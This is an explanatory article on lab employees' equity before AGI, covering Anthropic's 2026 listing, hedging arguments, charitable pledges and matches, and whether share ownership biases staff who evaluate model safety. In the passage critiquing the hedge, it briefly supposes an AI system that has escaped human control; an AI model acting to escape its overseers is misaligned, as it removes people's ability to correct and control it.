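# Working at frontier AI labs partly to accumulate equity before AGI

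## How lab equity works and why people want it before AGI

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to shares. Some people take jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies partly to collect this equity before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI here means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. These employees expect their shares to rise enormously in value before then. Some want the money as protection in case people can earn little from their work in the future. Others plan to give it away, often to fund AI safety work. The plan to donate draws largely on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund what does the most good, and on its idea of earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the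 income.

For years this wealth was mostly on paper. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after a sale at $83 a share that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Thousands of its staff then had holdings with a daily market price.

### From grant to cash

A lab usually sets a new hire's equity award in dollars, then converts it into shares at the company's current valuation. The number of shares then stays fixed while their price changes. Some awards are stock options, which let the employee buy shares later at a price fixed on the day of the grant. Others are restricted stock units, which are promises to give the employee shares for free. Anthropic's final prospectus listed about 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*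 (2026). *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) put the average option price at $2.91, so an employee who bought at that price and sold at $83 would gain about $80 a share.

Employees come to own the award gradually, through vesting. A common schedule lasts four years, with nothing vesting in the first twelve months and steady monthly or quarterly vesting after that. Employees who leave early lose the unvested part.

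Vested shares in a private company are still hard to turn into cash because no public market exists for them. Labs address this with tender offers, which are organised sales in which employees may sell some of their shares to approved buyers. OpenAI has relied heavily on these. In October 2025, its current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a valuation of $500 billion. Some Anthropic employees also sold part of their holdings privately before the company listed, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

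When a company goes public, insiders normally agree to a lock-up, which bars them from selling most of their shares for a set period so that heavy selling does not drive down the price. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. For most holders the lock-up lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, though it could end sooner after the first-quarter results. The founders must wait up to 365 days to sell some of their shares, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

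### What a grant turned into

Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold in fourteen months. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. In late May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Days later Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted draft listing papers to the US securities regulator. On November 18 it sold 980 million shares at $83, above its marketed range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion.

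| Date | Event | Share price | Company value (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Private funding round | – | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Private funding round | – | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | Private funding round | – | $965 billion |
| November 18, 2026 | Listing price | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion |
| November 19 | First close, after opening at $111.50 | $97.17 | $1.76 trillion |
| November 20 | Close | $88.91 | $1.61 trillion |
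| November 23 | Close | $87.64 | $1.58 trillion |
| November 24 | Close, after a low of $75.61 | $81.91 | $1.48 trillion |
| December 4 | Highest price so far, during trading | $124.08 | $2.24 trillion |

The values after the listing scale the $1.5 trillion figure by the share price. That figure is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that will exist only if staff use their options and receive their stock units. Lower figures in the press usually leave those shares out. Cameron's article, for instance, gives the company's value as over $2 trillion during the first day and $1.27 trillion at the close. The share price fell far less than that, so the two figures are almost certainly based on different share counts.

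The swings were large even for a new stock. On November 23 the Nasdaq rose about 6% while Anthropic fell, as Canelakes noted. The next day the shares dropped below the listing price before the market opened (Reuters, *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*, 2026) and closed below it, at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). They then rose for seven straight sessions, reaching a record on December 4 (Yicai, *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高*, 2026). The lock-up kept employees from selling during most of this period.

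Anthropic's value grew from $183 billion in September 2025 to $1.5 trillion, a factor of 8.2, which would turn a $200,000 award from that month into about $1.6 million. That figure, the one people quote, is too high because Anthropic also sold new shares, which left existing holders with a smaller fraction of the company. If each valuation includes the new money, the February and May rounds and the listing diluted earlier holders by about 19%, which reduces the award to roughly $1.3 million. Federal and California income tax would take close to half of a stock-unit award of that size. On a four-year vesting schedule, a person who joined in September 2025 had served only 14 of the 48 months by the listing, so the vested part was worth something like $200,000 after tax. The rest depended on the person staying and on the share price.

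People who joined earlier did far better. The pool of options and stock units was worth about $232.5 billion at the listing price, or $43.9 million for each of some 5,300 employees. That average is misleading because it includes unvested awards and some held by former staff, and ignores tax. Holdings are also very unequal. Cameron cites estimates that 600 early employees each hold more than $100 million, while at most 2,800 hold more than $10 million. Close to half the staff therefore hold less than a quarter of the average.

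### Equity as a hedge against losing one's wages

The personal motive comes from a fear of joining what people in technology circles call the "permanent underclass", those who own little when AI replaces human labour and can never catch up.

Proponents argue that money can easily buy buildings and machines today, but that talent is harder to buy because the best people are scarce, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work on someone else's project. They cite Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but fell far behind. AI workers would remove this bottleneck, because anyone who can pay for the computers could run as many copies of the best AI researcher as they like. A dollar of capital would then achieve more than it does now, while an hour of human work would achieve and earn less.

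People without money would also find it harder to rise. Those who have become rich or powerful from that position have mostly done so through exceptional work, by founding companies or making discoveries. A venture fund that can pay for hundreds of AI-run start-ups doesn't need a founder without money. Governments have invested in education and health partly because skilled workers make a country strong, and workers have had leverage because they could strike. Both pressures weaken once AI does the work. On this view, what people own when AGI arrives permanently determines their place in society.

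For someone who believes this, lab equity works as insurance. Financial advisers normally warn employees against holding their employer's stock, since they could lose both their job and their savings if the company goes bankrupt. But in the AGI scenario, a lab employee loses their job because the product succeeded, which also makes their shares more valuable. If the lab fails and AI stalls, the shares may be worthless, but ordinary jobs still exist.

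Critics doubt that ownership would survive such a change. A share is a legal claim that has value only while a state enforces it. A government could nationalise the labs, whoever controlled the most powerful AI systems could ignore outside shareholders, and an AI system that had escaped human control would have no reason to pay dividends. OpenAI warned its early investors that it may be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". This worry is serious, but it weakens the hedge less than it first seems to, because if all property became worthless, a person who held shares would end up no worse off than one who held cash. The possibility matters more when deciding whether to give up years of more meaningful or enjoyable work for wealth that may never be usable.

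Redistribution could also prevent an underclass. If AI makes the economy many times larger, the rich could keep everyone comfortable by giving away a small share of their wealth. Suppose American billionaires own $6 trillion and give away 1% of it. For that 1% to provide $500,000 to every person on Earth, their wealth would have to double about 16 times, which is implausible at today's growth rates but less so in an economy that doubles every year. People who expect an underclass reply that comfort isn't their main concern, and that transfers would depend on the goodwill of people who no longer need anyone's labour. They can also cite the historian Walter Scheidel, who argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large reductions in inequality have come from mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from peaceful policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares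 some of the worry. Fore quotes his warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", after which Amodei called on those at the front of the boom to give away wealth and power.

Human work may also keep some of its value. People may still want human politicians, priests, nurses and performers even when machines could do the job, and laws may reserve some roles for humans. As long as AI can do most of a job but not all of it, the part left to humans can become more valuable. No one knows how long such a phase would last. A slow transition would give people time to save from their wages, which would make it less urgent to own equity before AGI.

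Together, these objections narrow the argument but don't settle the matter. The argument still supports owning some capital before AGI, but it doesn't show that the capital has to be stock in one lab, or that a few million dollars would secure anyone's standing in a world ranked by wealth. Each of Anthropic's founders already holds about $20 billion. Many of the people most worried about labour-replacing AI are also less concerned with who ends up richest than with ordinary people as a whole losing their influence, which private share ownership does little to prevent.

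### Equity as a hedge for a cause

Mission hedging applies the same logic to a donor's cause instead of the donor's own needs. The donor holds assets that pay most in the futures where the cause most needs money. The standard example is a climate charity that holds oil shares. If oil booms, climate damage grows, and so does the charity's budget for fighting it. A donor who worries about dangerous AI might hold AI stocks for the same reason.

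To compare equity with cash, let R be the amount that a dollar of equity grows to, and let V be the good that a dollar does in a given future. A dollar held as cash stays a dollar. Equity is the better holding when

E[R × V] > E[V],

where E means the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

As an invented example, suppose AI progress has a 30% chance of being fast, in which case equity returns four times the money invested, and a 70% chance of being slow, in which case equity shrinks to 0.2 times that money. Suppose also that a dollar does 2 units of good if progress is fast, because the danger is urgent, and 1 unit if it is slow.

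- Equity scores 0.3 × 4 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 1 = 2.54.
- Cash scores 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.30.

Now suppose that a dollar does only 0.4 units of good in the fast future, because other donors have already funded the best projects or because too little time remains to spend the money well.

- Equity scores 0.3 × 4 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.62.
- Cash scores 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.82.

The shares return an average of 1.34 times the money in both cases, so the answer reverses only because the usefulness of the money changes. In this example, the donor should prefer cash if a dollar does less than about 62% as much good in the fast future as in the slow one. In general, E[R × V] equals the average return times the average usefulness, plus the covariance of the two, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The covariance adds 0.80 to the score in the first case and subtracts 0.48 in the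 second.

The example leaves out risk. For most causes the first million dollars does more good than the tenth, so a donor should not put everything into one volatile asset, even if its average score is highest. *A Preliminary Model of Mission-Correlated Investing* (2022), by Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for altruists, accounts for these diminishing returns using standard portfolio theory. It adds a variable for the state of the cause, such as the pace of AI progress, which changes how much good money can do. Dickens concluded that altruists should devote roughly 5–20% of their combined portfolio to mission hedging.

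A textbook version of the problem shows why the share is so modest. If returns and usefulness both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the hedging motive adds

ρ × s / (γ × σ)

to the fraction of a portfolio that belongs in the asset. Here ρ is the correlation between the asset's return and the usefulness of money, s is how much that usefulness varies, σ is the asset's volatility, and γ measures how quickly extra dollars lose their value. With invented but plausible inputs (ρ = 0.4, s = 0.3, σ = 0.6, γ = 1.5) the addition is about 13%. An employee with nine-tenths of their wealth in one lab's shares is far beyond anything that such a calculation would recommend. If ρ is negative, the formula tells the donor to hold less of the asset than an ordinary investor would.

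The main dispute is over the sign of ρ, which could well be negative for lab equity. The shares are worth most if the lab succeeds, which may be when donations matter least. Hundreds of colleagues who support similar causes would become rich on the same day, so those causes would receive a glut of donations. Fast progress would also leave fewer years to train researchers or change laws, and vesting and lock-ups could use up some of that time. The lab might also prosper because its models turned out to be easy to control, in which case safety work would need the money less. But money could be very valuable during fast progress if AI systems can do safety research themselves and donors can buy more of it. A donor who wants to use the mission-hedging argument has to take a position on these questions, even though the shares have a high expected return.

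### Buying the exposure without the job

Both hedges are arguments for owning AI companies. Neither is directly an argument for working at one.

Before the November 2026 listing, outsiders could get some of this exposure through public companies. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Dina (2026), *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Those stakes were worth roughly $145 billion and $135 billion at the May 2026 valuation, but both companies were worth trillions, so most of each dollar invested in them bought online shops, advertising and data centres. Makers of AI chips offered a broader bet on fast progress. None of these investments matched an early Anthropic option at a price of a few dollars, and ordinary investors had little access to the private funding rounds, so the job gave people something that was hard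 to buy.

That advantage is mostly gone. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its listing for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), and anyone with a brokerage account can now buy more. On December 21 the stock joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, under fast-track rules (MarketWatch, 2026, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*). Funds with over $800 billion in assets track that index, and they are estimated to buy about $6 billion of Anthropic stock (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected*). That is less than 1% of their assets, so people who want a real hedge will still have to buy the shares themselves.

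A new employee whose stock units Anthropic prices at $124 gets the same growth per dollar as an outside investor who buys shares at $124. For a new $200,000 award to repeat the rise to $1.6 million, Anthropic would have to be worth about $18 trillion, more than three times the $5.12 trillion value of Apple, the largest listed company. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, questioned the $2 trillion value Anthropic briefly reached on its first day of trading. He told Cameron that the company now has to grow into a valuation that "assumes it wins at absolutely everything".

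A lab job still offers high pay, and someone without savings can build up a stake faster on a lab's payroll than on most others. Staff at a lab that remains private can also still acquire equity before the public can. But an outside investor can sell on any day and choose how much to hold, with no vesting schedule or lock-up, and doesn't have to judge the safety of a company in which they have most of their wealth.

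## Anthropic's pledges and how shares become donations

When employees pledge part of their equity to charity, Anthropic donates shares of its own to match. It adds three for every one pledged by people who joined early. Outside investors can now buy Anthropic stock as easily as employees can earn it, but they don't get this match, so someone who wants to earn money to donate still has a reason to work there rather than just buy the stock.

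Press reports often combine this programme with the cofounders' promise to give away most of their own shares and a fund that the company created with its stock. The three differ in who has promised what and in how soon a charity could receive any of the money.

| Pool | Value at $83 a share | Who is bound | When money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee pledges and match | About $20 billion pledged, plus $46 billion in matches | Employees, once their shares are in a charitable account; Anthropic, under the plan's terms | Mostly from spring 2027 |
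| Cofounders' pledge | About $112 billion | Nobody | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | Anthropic, which also controls the fund | No timetable |

The employee figures are the least certain. Canelakes reported TechCrunch's estimate that, at $95 a share, staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw $53 billion in matches. The table scales that estimate down to the listing price. At the record price of December 4, everything in the table would be worth about 50% more.

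### The employee match

People who joined Anthropic in its first years could pledge up to half of their equity and receive a 3-to-1 match. Around the start of 2025 the company cut the offer for new staff to a 1-to-1 match on up to a quarter of their equity, but earlier employees kept the old terms. About half of the staff take part.

For an employee with $1 million in shares who pledges the maximum, the two sets of terms work out as follows.

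| | Earlier staff | Newer staff |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Anthropic's match | $1,500,000 | $250,000 |
| Total for charity | $2,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Kept by the employee | $500,000 | $750,000 |

Each dollar that reaches charity costs the earlier employee 25 cents and the newer one 50 cents, before any tax benefit. A person who joins today with a $200,000 award can get at most $50,000 in matching donations, compared with $300,000 under the old terms.

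TechCrunch's estimate implies that Anthropic matches each pledged share with an average of 2.3 shares. If so, roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock falls under the old terms, which makes sense because early staff hold most of the equity.

Other shareholders pay for the match through dilution. At $95 a share, $53 billion is about 560 million shares, or about 3% of the company. Anthropic spends no cash on these shares but has to record their value as an expense. Weinberg describes in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* how the size of that expense surprised some readers of the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors. The matching shares are Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as ordinary stock but no vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares generally convert into ordinary voting shares when their holder sells them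 to an unaffiliated buyer.

### The cofounders' pledge

In an essay in January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that he and the other six cofounders would give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes then put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, so the promise was worth around $21 billion. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, and at the listing price the same promise comes to

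1.69 billion × 80% × $83 ≈ $112 billion.

No one could enforce the founders' 80% giving pledge. In its listing documents, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that they could use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles.

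Earlier pledges give some reason for doubt. Signers of the Giving Pledge, started by Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett, promise to give away most of their wealth, but critics point out that most have not yet done so. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He still expects AI donors to move faster than earlier ones, because they believe AI's dangers and opportunities are both close.

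Anthropic's founders also lack a common reason to delay giving, which is that donating shares usually means giving up votes. A company owned by the seven founders holds one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but no right to profits. A founder has a say in how that company votes while retaining 2% of the ordinary shares he or she held at the listing. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares, well beyond the promised 80%, without losing influence over the special share's votes. The founders don't control the whole board, however, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint a majority of directors.

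### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 and contributed 846.8 million shares to it, 5% of the company. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may choose to add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price, which would put the first trigger near $124.50 a share. On December 4 the stock came within 42 cents of that trigger. Reaching it would let the board add shares worth more than $40 billion.

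The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, not a 501(c)(3), the usual form of tax-exempt charity in the United States. Anthropic chose this structure so that the fund could support nonprofits and also pay groups of people directly, such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. The drawback is that the shares stay under the company's control until the fund spends them. A limited liability company also doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year, whereas US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets, which would be $3.5 billion for a fund of $70 billion. Anthropic says it will disclose more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

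### From pledge to grant

The earlier employee's pledge of $500,000 of stock at the listing price, plus the match, comes to about 24,100 shares meant for charity. Many employees will put their pledged shares into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account run by a sponsoring organisation such as Daffy, one of the providers that work with Anthropic. The employee can deduct the gift from taxable income immediately and avoids capital gains tax on the shares, but the gift is irrevocable. The sponsor owns the money, and the donor can only recommend which charities should get it.

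The lock-up then stops many employees from giving away or selling most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Meanwhile, the value of the shares changes. The 24,100 shares were worth $2 million at the listing price, $1.82 million at the low of November 24 and $2.99 million at the high of December 4. A pledge of shares is worth whatever they sell for, so a charity that budgets for the highest figure risks a shortfall it cannot control.

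Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, so donors don't have to recommend any grants once their shares have become cash. Choosing good grants takes time, and these donors are busy people who may believe they are working through the most important years in history. Many could put it off until it is too late for the money to help. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects the opposite and says that people in AI are already giving, although his company makes money from such accounts.

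Donors can hire or consult professional grantmakers, but AI safety has few of them. By one estimate from early 2026, between 30 and 60 people in the world seriously evaluate grants in the field. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, had three grant investigators on its technical safety team in late 2025, and they handled more than $140 million that year. If $66 billion from employees and matching donations were released evenly over ten years, and a tenth of it went to technical safety, that would be $660 million a year, nearly five times what the team handled. The team's record suggests that hiring could close the gap. When it tripled its staff, its grants grew almost as fast, with no clear loss of quality.

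Donor-advised funds also cannot support most political work. They generally give to 501(c)(3) charities, which may do only limited lobbying and cannot take part in election campaigns. Some people who care about AI safety think this excludes the best opportunities. In 2025 AI safety advocates were spending only about $10 million a year on influencing US policy, while leading industry figures had announced more than $100 million to oppose regulation. At least one donor who had put much of his wealth in a donor-advised fund came to regret it because of the limits on political giving. A donor can partly work around these limits through a swap, using the fund to support a charity that a second donor favours while the second donor supports a political group in exchange.

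The match makes it harder to choose between giving to charity and supporting a political group. An earlier employee can turn $1 of stock into $4 for charity. If the same employee sells that stock to fund a political group, top federal and California tax rates could take about 37 cents of the gain, leaving 63 cents. The political gift would have to do more than six times as much good per dollar to match the charitable one, or about three times as much for a newer employee. This comparison applies only to shares that qualify for the match, so an employee who has already pledged the maximum can spend the rest on politics without giving up any matching money.

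Anthropic has also barred the Public Benefit Fund from political giving, although the fund's legal form would permit it. The company has funded policy advocacy separately, giving $40 million this year to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that supports AI safeguards.

### What charities have received

Very little of the money in the three pools has visibly reached a working charity, though employees' grants are often private, so outsiders can't know the full total. The clearest payment comes from a separate commitment by the company. In November Anthropic pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, to be spent on Bay Area nonprofits through 2027. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, the social services charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy programme.

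Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. It promised another $150 million for Claude Corps, which sends people who are early in their careers to work at nonprofits and show them how to use AI. With the San Francisco gift, these commitments total $400 million, about 0.3% of the estimated $136 billion in the Public Benefit Fund and the employee programme at the listing price.

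Less is known about giving at OpenAI, even though its staff have been able to sell shares for longer. In the online discussion *What do we know about AI company employee giving?*, one participant knew of no donation match at OpenAI, and another wrote that its employees are not allowed to borrow against their equity. Google matches gifts, but only up to $10,000 a person. The largest charitable holding in OpenAI is the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's stake of about a quarter of the company, which was worth around $220 billion in spring 2026. Like Anthropic's fund, that stake is not evidence of what employees do with their own money.

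### Giving now or waiting

Employees who mean to donate have argued since at least 2025 about whether to sell and give as early as possible. Those in favour argue that the expected glut of donations would use up the best projects' room for funding. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Jeff Kaufman, who directs the pandemic early-detection group SecureBio Detection, made the case for front-loading in December 2025, when the listing was only a possibility. He argued that donors who share the outlook of Anthropic's staff should give more before the staff's money arrives, while funding is scarce, and less afterwards.

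Early gifts can also make later ones more useful. A grant that lets an organisation hire this year gives it more experienced staff next year, and they can train others and put larger sums to use. This matters especially in policy, where relationships with legislators take years to build and an accident could create an opening for new laws. As with mission hedging, the gains from waiting may be largest when little time remains to spend them. Opponents of regulation who own AI stocks would also be richer by then, so political influence would cost more.

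The case for waiting rests partly on growth in the shares and partly on learning. A donor who gives everything today may find a much better cause next year. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter:

- A dollar for the donor's favourite project now does as much good as $1.70 for that project in a year. If nothing else mattered, waiting would pay only if the shares were likely to grow by more than 70%.
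- In a year, the donor may have found something better. A sum of $1.40 that can go anywhere is therefore worth as much as $1.70 reserved for today's favourite.
- The required growth falls from 70% to 40%.

The freedom to change one's mind is worth about 21% here (1.70 / 1.40 ≈ 1.21). This makes waiting easier to justify, but it is still hard to justify. Supporters of early giving add that much of what donors learn comes from the results of earlier grants, so donors would learn less if they all waited.

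Anthropic's shares easily exceeded that threshold. After dilution, a stake held from September 2025 to the listing grew about 6.6 times. To match the good done by waiting, a donor who sold in 2025 would need those early gifts to have done about 6.6 times as much good per dollar as gifts funded by selling at the listing price. Seed money for a new organisation might have been that effective, but a donor's whole budget probably would not have been. Holding looks wise in hindsight, but the same bet could have ended in a crash. The past gain is also a poor guide to the next year. From a price of $124, growth of 40% would take the shares to about $174 and the company's value to more than $3 trillion.

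How much the glut matters also depends on which cause a donor supports. Amodei, his cofounder Jack Clark and the Anthropic philosopher Amanda Askell have all signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income to effective charities, but such charities work on far more than AI. *What do we know about AI company employee giving?* complains that many lab staff give mainly to other causes. Programmes against extreme poverty can absorb billions of dollars before extra money does much less good, so their donors lose less by waiting. The argument for giving quickly is strongest in small fields such as AI safety policy, where a few million dollars can still change how many groups exist. Many of the people who make this argument, including Kaufman, run organisations that depend on donations, which is a reason to check their claims about how much good extra money would do.

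The listing lets staff sell in stages after the lock-up. Before it, those who skipped a private sale could not know when the next would come. Staff can also now donate shares, sell them and choose grants at different times. They can move shares into a donor-advised fund, sell them there, and hold a broader mix of investments while they look for good grants. This protects the money from a fall in one company's share price, but it also makes donors more comfortable delaying grants.

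The lock-up also means that much of the new giving will come after the same few weeks in spring 2027. Until then, donors with cash will probably face less competition for good projects than they ever will again. Charities have to decide how much to expand before the money arrives, and some remember what happened in 2022, when the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX sharply increased funding for AI safety. People left their jobs to start new organisations, but the exchange collapsed within months and the funding ended.

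## Whether equity distorts judgment about safety

The shares that may one day pay for safety research also give lab staff a financial reason to believe that their employer's models are safe. Before a lab releases a powerful model, some employees test it for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and executives decide how to respond to the results. If they hold the model back, the lab loses revenue and its share price may fall. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $2 million if the price fell by 20%.

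Equity could affect safety decisions in two ways. An employee might recognise a danger and keep quiet to protect the money. Or the money might change what the employee believes, so that even an honest person finds ambiguous test results reassuring. Most of the debate is about the second possibility, because good intentions don't protect against it.

### Paying evaluators in cash

In 2024 the AI safety writer Adam Scholl proposed that labs pay the people who evaluate risk in cash instead of equity. He pointed out that nearly everyone responsible for sounding the alarm inside a lab stood to lose a lot of money by doing so, and thought labs could easily avoid this.

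Some readers objected to the cost of replacing equity with cash, but Scholl's proposal covers only evaluators. By one estimate at the time, mid-level engineers and researchers at the large labs earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At that rate, replacing the equity would cost nearly $600 million a year for 1,000 people, but under $30 million for 50 evaluators. Anthropic can easily afford the smaller amount since its listing.

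Recruitment is a harder problem, because cash doesn't multiply in value as early stock awards did. A lab could offer evaluators more cash to make up for the lost upside, but nobody knows in advance how much would be enough. If evaluators ended up earning much less than their colleagues, researchers who care about both safety and money might work on making models more capable instead. Labs would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator, since the executives who make the final decision usually hold far more equity than the people who run the tests.

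Another objection is that equity can make a warning more persuasive. An evaluator who owns shares can tell colleagues that a delay will hurt the evaluator as well as them. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone they see as one of their own. Scholl's supporters replied that a lab whose response to danger depends on the evaluator's loyalty or personal sacrifice already has a broken safety process. The person who raised the objection agreed that labs should pay evaluators in cash. The argument is even weaker outside the company, because many people already suspect that labs talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful.

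### The dispute over Joe Carlsmith's shares

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained publicly why he was joining Anthropic, where he would help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. He had spent almost seven years at the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and he believed the technology had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. Scholl asked why someone in that position was comfortable taking equity, when a basic precaution would be to make sure he wouldn't lose a fortune by concluding that a model was unsafe.

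An Anthropic employee who held equity replied that his shares barely affected his decisions. He couldn't remember ever thinking about them while arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. He said that if money did influence him, he would put more effort into reducing his taxes. He thought that friends and colleagues distort people's judgment far more than equity does, and that even whether someone lives in Berkeley or San Francisco matters at least ten times as much.

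Critics answered that people can't observe everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence of not having one. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. His point about social pressure may well be right, but it doesn't justify ignoring the influence of equity. A person can refuse equity and also plan to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company.

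Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the equity would largely remove it, but he accepted the equity for now. The money could fund large donations and his own projects, give him security and help his family. He was unsure what norm would be best for labs as a whole, and said he would reconsider as his role and the situation changed. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value. That is a sensible precaution, but the plan to reconsider depends on Carlsmith noticing when the shares have begun to affect his judgment, which his critics doubt anyone can do.

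Pledging shares to charity only partly removes the financial incentive to protect the share price. Suppose an early Anthropic employee has $1 million in shares, and a safety decision would cut the price by 10%. Without a pledge, the employee loses $100,000. If the employee has irrevocably pledged half the shares and receives the full three-to-one company match, the personal loss falls to $50,000, but the charities lose $200,000. The employee has less to lose personally, but the total amount that depends on the share price has risen from $1 million to $2.5 million.

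For someone who cares deeply about those charities, the charities' loss could weigh more than the personal one. Protecting money for a good cause may also be easier to rationalise, since it doesn't feel selfish. The Anthropic employee observed that his own pledge hardly changes this motive, because his colleagues hold far larger sums that they are likely to give to similar causes. By that reasoning, even an employee paid entirely in cash would have an altruistic reason to want Anthropic's shares to rise.

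### Experiments on self-serving judgment

The closest experimental evidence comes from studies of lawsuits and accounting. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which people judged the same facts differently depending on which side they were on. A later experiment, reported in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), paired 98 business students as plaintiffs and defendants. Both sides read the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000. They then guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy, and tried to settle the case.

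Plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than defendants', and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. When the researchers asked a second group to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing, the gap fell to $4,676 and only 4% failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

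When people learn which side they are on also matters. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 version of the experiment in which some participants learned their side before reading the case and others only afterwards. Those who knew their side from the start failed to settle more often. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a replication with largely similar results. Lab staff resemble the participants who knew their side from the start, since they usually have shares before they see a model's test results.

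Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting cases that the rules didn't clearly settle. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked members of the public to act as agents for the buyer or seller of a company. Each agent privately estimated the company's value and earned a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents estimated $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

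That second experiment also gives some support to the Anthropic employee. The agents' pay scheme had no significant effect on their private estimates, and even those on a flat fee favoured their own side, so belonging to a side seemed to matter more than money. But the experiment had only 56 agents in six groups, and the payments were worth a few dollars, so Moore and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect of pay.

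These experiments can't show how much a lab employee's shares matter. Millions of dollars might bias people more than a few dollars would, or might make them more careful. Lab staff also have a reason to be accurate that the participants lacked, because a dangerous enough model could kill them and their families. And a release decision passes through several people and written rules, which may catch one person's bias, or reinforce it if everyone owns the same stock. But the experiments do make it hard to accept an employee's sincerity as proof of good judgment. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals can fail to notice how far such conflicts have compromised them.

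### When safety and money conflicted

OpenAI once used equity to discourage criticism directly. Until May 2024, it told departing staff that they could lose equity they had already vested unless they signed an agreement not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped the threat and he kept the equity. That June, he and eight other current and former employees accused the company of "recklessly racing" towards AGI, as OnLabor recounts. Nobody knows how many people OpenAI's threat silenced, since those who signed had promised not to criticise the company.

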